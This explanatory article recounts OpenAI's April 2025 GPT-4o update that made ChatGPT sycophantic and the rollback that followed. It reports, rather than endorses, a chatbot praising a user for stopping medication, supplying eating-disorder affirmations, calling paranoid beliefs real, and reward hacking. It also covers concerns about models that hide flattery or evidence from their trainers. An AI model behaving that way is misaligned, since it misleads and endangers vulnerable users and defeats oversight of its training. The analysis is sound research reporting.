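# OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the language of character it provoked

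## ChatGPT's default personality and the problem of sycophancy before April 2025

OpenAI released the large language model GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, for more than a year. In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version that praised users and agreed with them so freely that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first full statement on the withdrawal.

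OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for a series of models, so ChatGPT's manner could change overnight while users saw the same name. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company counted five major updates since the launch, all "focused on changes to personality and helpfulness". The entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes, vary in detail. In August 2024 OpenAI joked about "bug fixes and performance improvements", reported that users tended to prefer the new version, and admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the replies differed. In November it promised more natural writing. In January 2025 the model became "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji, and on 27 March OpenAI released a version (the March version, from here on) that it described as more intuitive and collaborative, with fewer emoji. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison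 (2025) considered the March version a significant upgrade but was frustrated that OpenAI had announced it in a single tweet.

OpenAI's term for that manner, as it appears to a user who has not asked for anything else, is the "default personality".

### Post-training, system prompts and the Model Spec

A chatbot begins as a base model, a network of artificial neurons that has processed a very large amount of text and can continue whatever text it receives. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the neurons connect. A base model makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it further to give answers, a stage called post-training.

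OpenAI described the process in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the company takes a broad set of ideal replies, written by people or by existing models, and adjusts the model's weights so that its output resembles them. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model generates replies to a prompt, reward signals score each reply, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules, and whether users like it.

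These signals can pull in different directions, which makes their relative weighting important. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that training used only two signals, accuracy *a* and user liking *l*, and added them up as

*R = w₁a + w₂l*.

Training can produce flattery even if nobody wants it, because the weights given to accuracy and liking affect which reply scores higher. For example, a blunt reply might score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for liking, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on liking, the blunt reply scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.58. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.60.

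OpenAI can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message and normally hidden from the user. Editing the prompt changes the text the model responds to but not its weights. In May 2025, for instance, OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In January 2026 it used the same method to make a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational, under the heading "Personality System Prompt Update". Such an edit is quick, and deleting the new lines undoes it. But the tendencies that training has built into the weights remain, and the prompt has to counteract them in every conversation. Each major GPT-4o update, by contrast, involved new post-training, which could change the tendencies themselves, and reversing an update meant restoring an older set of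 weights.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published document on how it wants its models to behave. The company shared a first draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The edition current when the April update went out was OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated 11 April. It combines general principles with sample exchanges, each marked as compliant or as a violation. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but concedes in the introduction that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. This edition already had a rule against sycophancy, directly after the rule against lying, which also forbids white lies. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o internally "for a while" before the update.

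### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to say what will please the user instead of what is accurate or warranted. Its forms include flattery (unearned praise) and giving up a correct answer because the user objects.

A hypothetical case helps to distinguish sycophancy from similar behaviour. A user plans to quit a salaried job and put $30,000 of savings into a candle subscription business. Fixed costs are $5,000 a month, each subscriber brings in $10 a month after materials, and the plan assumes 1,000 subscribers from the first month with no advertising. The user asks ChatGPT what it thinks of the plan.

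A candid reply might be, "The plan needs 1,000 subscribers at once, and you haven't explained where they would come from. With 100, you would lose $4,000 a month and run out of savings in under eight months. I wouldn't resign yet."

A kind reply could be "You've obviously put a lot of care into these candles, and I can see why you'd like to work for yourself. But the subscriber figure worries me. With 100 subscribers instead of 1,000, you'd lose $4,000 a month and run out of money in under eight months. Could you sell a small batch while you still have a salary?"

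A sycophantic response might be, "This is brilliant. You've seen something most founders miss, and having the courage to walk away from a safe job is exactly what will set you apart. Go for it!"

The kind reply is as warm as the sycophantic one, but its user still learns about the $4,000. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a test, under which a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering view of themselves. The reply must shift towards that cue, which can mean giving unfounded praise or leaving out a correction. The shift must also damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, meaning the reply's grounding in fact, its scrutiny of the user's premises and its willingness to correct. All three candle replies respond to the same cue, the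 user's evident hope for the plan. The candid reply doesn't shift towards it, the kind reply sympathises without leaving anything out, and the sycophantic reply omits the one number that matters. Under the same test, praise for a good plan is agreement rather than sycophancy. Li and colleagues have tried the test only in a pilot of 48 items, and its last condition requires the judge to know what a sound answer would have contained, which is much harder for a poem than for a budget.

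Sycophancy is distinct from factual error. If the candid reply had put the monthly loss at $400, it would have been wrong but not sycophantic, because the mistake would not have come from the user's hopes. The sycophantic reply contains hardly any sentences that could be checked and refuted. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which approaches the subject from communication research, draws the same line between sycophancy and hallucination, a model's invention of facts. It defines a sycophantic reply by its orientation towards pleasing the user, whether or not the reply is accurate.

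Sycophancy is harder to separate from warmth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating chatbot replies, with excitement and obsequiousness among its components. In its studies, people tended to view excitement favourably, but not obsequiousness. The studies also found a link between sycophancy and perceived empathy, so a company that trains for more warmth may get more sycophancy too.

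Specialists also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94 per cent called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. The respondents rated 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and their individual ratings agreed poorly. On average, they rated unwarranted praise at 1.74 and deference conveyed only through wording or tone at 0.21, close to neutral. Of the 70 papers the study reviewed, 44 dealt with models that openly side with a user's factual or logical error, and only 12 with open praise of the user. Flattery, for which the April update became notorious, was therefore among the less studied forms. A model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. One benchmark built around factual rebuttals ranked Google's Gemini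 the most sycophantic model it covered, while another built around social validation ranked Gemini the least.

### A word for a kind of person

"Sycophant" was an accusation against people long before anyone applied it to software. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to ancient Athens and to the Greek words for "fig" and "to reveal". It arose around the regulation of fig exports and came to mean someone who brought false accusations for personal advantage. The modern sense, servile flattery to gain favour, still implies a person acting out of calculated self-interest.

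The word "sycophant" still described a person when it entered AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The schemers have their own agendas and want access to the money. If the child asks applicants to explain their strategies, a sycophant can offer one that sounds good to an eight-year-old. A trial period doesn't help much either, because the child's approval is the only measure available and the child will pick whoever made the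 trial most pleasant.

In Cotra's analogy, the child represents the people who train a model, and the hiring process represents training. Like the child, they judge candidates by outward behaviour because they understand little of a network's inner workings. A sycophant model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. If a financial adviser model wins approval whenever customers appear to make money, it may learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes. Punishing it afterwards might correct it or teach it to hide the evidence better.

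Cotra's sycophant is far more alarming than a chatbot that overpraises a candle business, and she was writing about hypothetical, very capable systems. But both kinds of sycophancy arise because people reward what they approve of and sometimes approve of the wrong thing. Cotra also recorded the objection that her analogy is too anthropomorphic. More optimistic researchers expect that advanced models may have no long-term goals and may behave more like tools, or act largely out of habit.

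Later research mostly stopped assuming a motive but kept the word "sycophancy". Ye and colleagues note that recent papers treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output that arises from training on human feedback, and assume nothing about intent, which experimenters can seldom observe. Batzner and colleagues go further and recommend plainer labels, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that do not measure how people perceive the replies. They cite two researchers who made that substitution between two drafts of a paper in 2024. "Sycophancy" nevertheless remained in use, and OpenAI used it in April 2025.

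### Personality and character

Calling a colleague a sycophant criticises their character, while calling them chatty usually doesn't. In *Moral Character*, Badhwar (2013) defines a moral character as the set of traits, good or bad, that make someone the kind of person she is. In *On Personality*, a review of the philosopher Peter Goldie's book of that name, Van Hoorn describes personality as the mental traits that last, unlike passing thoughts and moods, and character as deeper traits that respond to reasons, such as kindness. The essay *character and personality* (2013) points out that many character traits are virtues or vices, for which people praise or criticise one another.

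For a chatbot, the working distinction is between manner and disposition. Emoji, jokes and sentence length are matters of manner, or personality in the narrow sense, and users can differ over them without being mistaken. Reliably pointing out a flaw in a business plan is a matter of character, because a person who kept quiet about it would deserve blame. Context determines which of the two a given wording reflects. In one of the Model Spec's sample exchanges, a user announces an offer from law school and the approved reply begins "Yessss congrats!", but the same enthusiasm about the candle plan would be a fault.

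The Model Spec makes a roughly similar division. OpenAI treats a professional tone as a guideline that context alone can override, so the model may answer "Yo!" when a user opens with "yooooooooo". The rules against lying and sycophancy rank higher. Only an explicit instruction can override them, and a user's obvious hope for good news does not count as one. The match is imperfect because OpenAI lists kindness, Goldie's own example of a character trait, under approachability, in a different chapter from honesty.

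In its statements about updates, OpenAI used the single word "personality" for nearly all of this. Ye and colleagues compared OpenAI's published rules with those of Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models. They conclude that OpenAI treats sycophancy chiefly as a failure to supply accurate information, while Anthropic treats it as a failure of character in someone the user trusts.

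## What the update did and how it was withdrawn

### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's 2 May account, the company began rolling out the April update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. That Friday, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update*, 2025). The release note gave only slightly more detail. It listed better timing in saving memories (details about a user that ChatGPT keeps between conversations), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive" and better at steering conversations "toward productive outcomes".

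Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly admitted the same day that the model "glazes too much" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). "Glazing" is internet slang for excessive praise. His admission came before the weekend's complaints.

Some of those complaints came from people using ChatGPT for ordinary work. The author Tim Urban gave it the latest chapters of a manuscript and felt "like Mark Twain", according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described asking for feedback on ideas for an outline and getting back "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever say that an idea was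 second-rate.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that day, about 48 hours after announcing the update, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". In the same post, quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025), he said there were also "some very good parts" and promised fixes, "some today and some this week". When a user asked for the old personality back, he replied that OpenAI would eventually have to "offer multiple options".

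He did not mention a withdrawal, but the company decided that Sunday to revert to the March version, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The investigation also reports that the April update was called HH internally and the March version GG.

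Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the older model. The teams that work on ChatGPT gathered that day in an improvised war room in San Francisco. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly". The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday 29 April Altman announced that it was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

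OpenAI published its first explanation that Tuesday, telling users that they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior" and promising changes to training, wider testing before release and a choice of default personalities. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI explained how it had trained and reviewed the update. It said that besides flattering people, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which the company now treated as a safety concern. It also conceded that its release notes had contained too little information, and said it had not actively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

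### The replies that users shared

The best-known replies were to people who seem to have been testing the model. Willison's (2025) favourite example is from a Reddit user who pitched ChatGPT a business selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and then "genius", praised the user's planning of production, safety and marketing, and added, "you're not selling poop. You're selling a feeling". According to the Reddit post's title, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000, but the passage Willison quotes contains no such advice. The pitch was almost certainly a joke, and the user published the prompt so that others could try it.

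Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar test, in which a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, relays a more methodical test by Matt Shumer, who gave the model worse and worse ideas until it rejected one. The person who started the thread thought this took four tries. A series like Shumer's is more informative than a single reply because it roughly shows how bad a plan had to be before the model objected, but one run of four questions is very little evidence.

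According to CNN (2025), another user made up a version of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway vehicle so that it kills fewer people. The user told ChatGPT they had saved a toaster at the cost of three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that the choice was "not 'wrong'" and merely showed what the user valued.

The reply that caused most alarm was to a Reddit user who reported telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and had gone through a spiritual awakening. "I am so proud of you," it answered, "And — I honor your journey." Windows Central quotes more of the reply, in which ChatGPT praised the "immense courage" it takes to leave the comfortable path that "others try to force you onto". If the user was sincere, ChatGPT had praised a possibly dangerous decision and portrayed people who disagreed with it as coercive. But it is unclear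 whether the user was sincere. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, treats the decision as the user's own. However, the user posted the exchange under a title warning that the update was "absurdly dangerous" and that someone would end up dead, which sounds more like someone testing the model. OpenAI declined to comment on the case when the BBC asked.

There is no such doubt about the eating disorder case. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that credits Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder, described welcoming hunger and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate the feeling. ChatGPT supplied them. Unlike the person pitching a business, who wanted an opinion and got an inflated one, this user told the model what kind of reply to give. A model that wasn't prone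 to flattery might have done the same if it followed instructions too readily. But the request contained clear signs of illness, and a good reply would have addressed them.

The exchanges that look sincere were mostly milder. DeepLearning.AI's article describes a man who said a vase reminded him of a picture by the Czech photographer Josef Sudek. ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". Goldman's outline is another such case, which Goldman reported first-hand. These cases are better evidence than the toaster exchange of what an ordinary user encountered that weekend, because nobody had designed the requests to make the model look foolish.

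All of this evidence has the same weaknesses. A genuine screenshot shows that ChatGPT produced a particular reply once, but not how often it would have done so, because the same prompt can yield different replies and people share the most striking ones. A screenshot may also omit earlier messages. Windows Central noted that only a snippet of the medication conversation was available, and an earlier request for unconditional support would change how the answer reads. Users can also write custom instructions, which shape every reply without appearing beside it, and OpenAI found that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases. The model version can be uncertain too. OpenAI spread the release over two days, changed the prompt on Sunday night and restored the old model over most of Monday and Tuesday, so two people comparing replies on Monday might have been using different models.

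OpenAI, which had access to far more conversations than any journalist, confirmed the general pattern, including the encouragement of anger and impulsive action. Gerken mentions a screenshot in which ChatGPT apparently praised a user for being angry at someone who had asked for directions, which closely fits OpenAI's description. The pattern is therefore well established, although nobody outside the company could say what share of replies it affected, and most individual cases remain unverified.

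Asking the model about its own behaviour was no help. BGR's reporter tried this on the Monday, and ChatGPT at first denied being sycophantic, describing itself as "professional, polite, and constructive". After it searched the web and found the complaints, it agreed with the prevailing opinion that there was a problem. OpenAI had probably changed the system prompt before the reporter asked, which may have influenced the first answer.

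### The emergency change to the system prompt

Rewriting the system prompt was the quickest repair available. On 29 April, Willison (2025) published a comparison of the prompts from before and after the change. Both texts came from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous poster outside OpenAI. Goldman's article relies on the same person, so the two reports do not corroborate each other. OpenAI confirmed that it had changed the prompt that night, but its confirmation did not cover the wording.

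In the earlier text, OpenAI instructed the model to adapt to "the user's tone and preference" as a conversation went on and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The replacement began, "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user". In it, OpenAI also told the model to be direct, to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and to maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty" that would represent OpenAI and its values.

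Much of the earlier passage concerns manner. A model that follows it will answer a joke with a joke and a terse question tersely, and few people would object. But a user's "vibe" can include an opinion. Someone elated about their candle business thinks it will succeed, and a model can hardly match the elation without seeming to share that belief. The later text removes this difficulty by giving the model a standard that does not depend on the user's mood. It keeps the warmth but requires praise to have some basis.

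For a few days, the "vibe" line seemed to have caused the sycophancy. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, had posted that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". Willison took this to mean that the line was responsible, and on 30 April he was still prepared to believe it because he had seen no denial. He later added a correction after OpenAI confirmed that the phrase was not the cause. Other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If they were right, the line was already there during the March version and cannot by itself explain a change that appeared in late April. It may still have worsened the behavior in combination with the new weights. OpenAI traced the main fault to training, particularly its use of users' ratings.

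If the fault was in the weights, the new system prompt could reduce its effects but not remove it. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, using its weights to turn all the text so far, including the system prompt, into probabilities for each next piece. An instruction to avoid flattery therefore makes flattering replies less likely but does not rule them out.

The effect is easier to see with some made-up figures. Let the instruction multiply the odds of a flattering reply by a constant *k*, so that

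*odds with the instruction = k × odds without it*.

If *k* is 1/9 and a dull factual question has even odds of drawing flattery, the instruction cuts the probability from 50 per cent to 10. If an excited user presents a life's dream and the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of flattery, the same instruction cuts the probability from 90 per cent to 50. No real prompt multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, but the example shows how an instruction can improve the average reply considerably and still leave frequent flattery in the conversations where training has made it most likely.

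During the rollback, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that OpenAI could not simply switch off sycophancy it had trained into a model, according to The Decoder. OpenAI took a less absolute position, crediting the new prompt with mitigating "much of the negative impact", though it gave no figures. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, described system prompts as having "a more limited impact" than changes in post-training.

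Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised a different worry with Goldman, that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". In the candle example, the reply would no longer open with "This is brilliant" but would still leave out the monthly loss of $4,000. The flattery would be harder to recognise, and the user would be no better informed. Adler did not claim that this had happened in April, but the possibility is a good reason not to judge a repair by whether words like "genius" disappear.

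### What the rollback restored

In its two posts, OpenAI called the restored model only an "earlier" or "previous" version of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in The New York Times, identify it as GG, the version from late March. DeepLearning.AI's article says it was the version dated 20 November 2024. The Times account is more credible because it draws on employees and agrees with OpenAI's release notes, which list 27 March as the date of the last GPT-4o update before April's. The confusion may have arisen because OpenAI released the March version without a dated name in its catalogue for outside developers, and promised to bring the improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks".

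The March version, GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had acknowledged this on 27 April when he complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it anyway because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its March release note, OpenAI claimed that GG wrote cleaner code for web pages, produced programs that consistently compiled and ran, and was better at handling prompts with several requests. Willison noted at the time that the model had gone straight to second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of replies.

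OpenAI could not, at least within a day, change how the model talked to people while keeping its mathematical ability. A version of GPT-4o is a single set of weights, and the training that improved its code had also shaped its manner. Restoring January's model would have brought back an older personality and weaker programming. The company chose a version that also flattered users but had caused no comparable outcry, and hundreds of millions of people went on using it. "More balanced" was a fair description of that model compared with the April update, but it could easily have led readers to think OpenAI had gone back to a version that did not flatter users.

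According to the system card, OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained in service, so users did not get back exactly what they had in mid-April. After 29 April, ChatGPT combined the March weights with the adjusted prompt, and an outsider who found it less effusive than before could not tell how much of the difference was due to each.

### Tests in the weeks after the rollback

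After the rollback, journalists and users tested whether the fault was gone. CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It said she might be one in a metaphorical sense, but that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". Nolan describes a screenshot from the weekend of complaints in which ChatGPT replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". The difference in prompts may explain part of the apparently large improvement, since Stewart asked a question while the earlier user made a declaration, which gives a sycophantic model much more to agree with.

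In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published on 8 May, Adler (sjadler, 2025) recalled that he had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities and wrote that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". He also wanted to know what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the restored model would pass. A test would not have prevented the release if the update had passed it, and the restored model could still fail a good test.

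About two weeks after the update, Wilkins argued in *AI Brown-Nosing Is Becoming a Huge Problem for Society* that there was little evidence of any repair. His main evidence was a test by the Seattle musician Giorgio Momurder, who simulated a paranoid crisis. Momurder told ChatGPT that family members were tormenting them and saying they needed medication, and that pop singers were sending them coded messages in lyrics. ChatGPT replied, "You are not delusional. What you're describing is real". This is at least as bad as anything from the weekend of the update. But Wilkins describes Momurder's post only as recent and does not date the conversation, so Momurder might have been talking to the April update, the March version or something in between. If it was the March version, the exchange is evidence that the rollback left a serious problem in place.

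In a later case, ChatGPT discouraged a Reddit user who said he was about to quit his job for a business plan, which he called awful when he posted the exchange. NDTV quotes ChatGPT as answering, "do not quit your job to pursue this idea. At least, not yet." When he claimed to have already sent his resignation, ChatGPT suggested ways to retract it. Tangermann's *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job* presented the exchange as a surprising departure from the groveling of the spring. ChatGPT's answer was close to what a candid adviser would have told the owner of the candle business, and quite unlike its response to the novelty-dung plan.

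Neither anecdote shows whether the rollback worked. Testing this would require running a fixed set of prompts many times on both versions, with the same system prompt and no stored memories. Ordinary users could no longer do that in ChatGPT once OpenAI had removed the April update. OpenAI published a broadly similar comparison in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. On messages chosen because they might elicit sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The results do not include the withdrawn version, and the GPT-4o that OpenAI tested was not necessarily the one it had restored in April.

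## How user ratings trained the model to flatter

Users can rate a ChatGPT reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For the April update, OpenAI turned those ratings into a new reward signal, so training favoured the kind of reply users had liked. The company later concluded that this signal, together with other changes, had probably made the model more sycophantic.

### OpenAI's two explanations

In its first post, on 29 April, OpenAI said the model flattered users because the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. To fix this, OpenAI proposed revising its use of feedback to put heavy weight on long-term satisfaction.

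The second post, three days later, described the training. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory updates and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. If this is right, the ratings both diluted the signal that restrained flattery and rewarded flattery themselves.

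OpenAI called this an "early assessment", hedged most of it with "may have" or "likely", and ended its list of changes with "among others". It did not say what the primary signal measured, how much weight the ratings had received, or how fresher data could make a model more flattering.

The posts also leave some doubt about what was new. In the first, OpenAI mentioned thumbs ratings among the things it ordinarily uses to teach its models. In the second, it described them as an additional reward signal introduced with this update. Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's statements could be true if it had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to choose model replies for supervised fine-tuning.

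OpenAI did not explain how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into rewards. During training the model writes new replies that no user has seen, so the training process has to estimate how users would have rated them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies in which a person has chosen the better one. This one would have to learn from ratings of single replies, which Lambert considered unusual but feasible. He suspected that it was too easy to over-optimise, meaning that training found replies with high predicted ratings that were not actually better.

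### How small changes can add up

A simple model of training shows how OpenAI's explanation could work. Let *P* be the score that the primary signal gives a reply, *U* the score from user ratings, and *w* the share of the total weight that goes to the ratings. The reward is then

*R = (1 − w)P + wU*.

Raising *w* gives the ratings more influence and takes the same amount away from the primary signal.

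A trained model does not always produce the reply with the highest reward. In the usual mathematical treatment, training balances the reward against a penalty for moving far from the model's starting behaviour. The best balance makes the chance of each reply proportional to

*(its starting chance) × exp(R/b)*,

where exp is the exponential function and *b* sets the strength of the penalty. When *b* is small, even a slight difference in reward changes the model's behaviour a lot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula as the starting point for their analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general name for training on people's preferences.

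Suppose the model can give the candle entrepreneur only two replies, one candid and one flattering, and both are equally likely before this training. The numbers here are invented, because OpenAI published no weights. The candid reply has *P* = 0.8 and *U* = 0.6, the flattering one has *P* = 0.5 and *U* = 0.9, and *b* is 0.1. With *w* at 0.2, the candid reply gets a reward of 0.76 and the flattering one 0.58. The flattering reply's reward is 0.18 lower, so its odds are exp(−0.18/0.1), or about 0.17 to 1, and the model flatters 14 per cent of the time. With *w* at 0.4, the rewards are 0.72 and 0.66, and the model flatters 35 per cent of the time.

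Now let the changes to memory and the fresher data each add 0.06 to the flattering reply's reward.

| Changes made | Flattery's lead in reward | Chance of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| None (*w* = 0.2) | −0.18 | 14% |
| Memory only | −0.12 | 23% |
| Fresher data only | −0.12 | 23% |
| More weight on ratings only (*w* = 0.4) | −0.06 | 35% |
| All three | +0.06 | 65% |

The model still gives the candid reply most of the time after any one of the changes, but it usually flatters after all three. Separately, the changes raise the chance of flattery by 21, 9 and 9 percentage points, which add up to 39, but together they raise it by about 50. The combined increase is larger because the changes multiply the odds of flattery, by 3.3, 1.8 and 1.8, or by 11 in total. This doesn't require any special interaction between memory and ratings.

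The example shows only that OpenAI's account is coherent. With other invented numbers, the ratings alone could cause nearly all the harm, or the three changes together could cause none.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta published the kind of figures that OpenAI withheld, for a similar signal in its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a Meta AI user would attach a heart to a reply. They then used its predictions to train a version of Meta's Llama 3. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the researchers set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

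Real users then sent each of the three versions at least a million prompts. Compared with the version trained without hearts, the middle version received 9.7 per cent more hearts and the third 28 per cent more. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. The replies did not get longer, but they became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

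At the highest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent. In some conversations the model produced goodbyes turn after turn, though the user had not asked to leave. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. Researchers call this reward hacking, because training reinforced a feature that went with approval in the data, even where it had no use. Unearned praise could spread in the same way if users give a thumbs-up to replies that praise them.

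Han and colleagues' experiment shows that a small weight on users' reactions can visibly change a model's manner, and that a larger one makes it considerably less helpful. Such reactions can also be unrepresentative. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, and hearts clustered in emotional conversations, yet the resulting signal shaped the model's replies to everyone. The experiment does not show that hearts make a model agree with false beliefs, because it measured tone, helpfulness and safety rather than sycophancy.

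The study is also relevant to OpenAI's promise to consider the long term. New users who gave a higher share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week. Thumbs-up ratings showed the same pattern more weakly, and thumbs-down ratings showed the opposite. These are correlations, and returning to a chatbot is only a rough measure of satisfaction. But they give little reason to expect that a model trained on long-term satisfaction would flatter less, because people may be satisfied with flattery for months.

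### Whether people prefer agreement

Researchers had connected sycophancy with human approval well before 2025. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to models trained on human feedback. Before each question came a short biography in which an imaginary user revealed a view on a subject such as politics or philosophy. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view. The tests were artificial and did not establish that the people who had rated the models' replies caused this tendency.

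In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on realistic tasks. All five gave warmer feedback on an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

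The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful reply from each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies.

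In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception and a truthful one. When the truthful reply merely contradicted the user, the sycophantic reply scored higher 95 per cent of the time. When the truthful reply also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still did so 45 per cent of the time. Human judges also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. In the candle example, a reply that explained the $4,000 monthly loss would have had a much better chance of outscoring flattery than one that merely rejected the plan.

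Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this reward model, but using the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of several replies from an older model reduced others. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so human ratings cannot have been the only source of the problem.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, further weakens the simple version of this story. It used a language model to separate warranted agreement from sycophancy by judging whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each reply endorsed it. The model's judgments matched the majority of three human judges in 92 per cent of 299 test cases. The researchers applied the model to three collections of human preferences, including the Anthropic dataset that Sharma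 and colleagues used.

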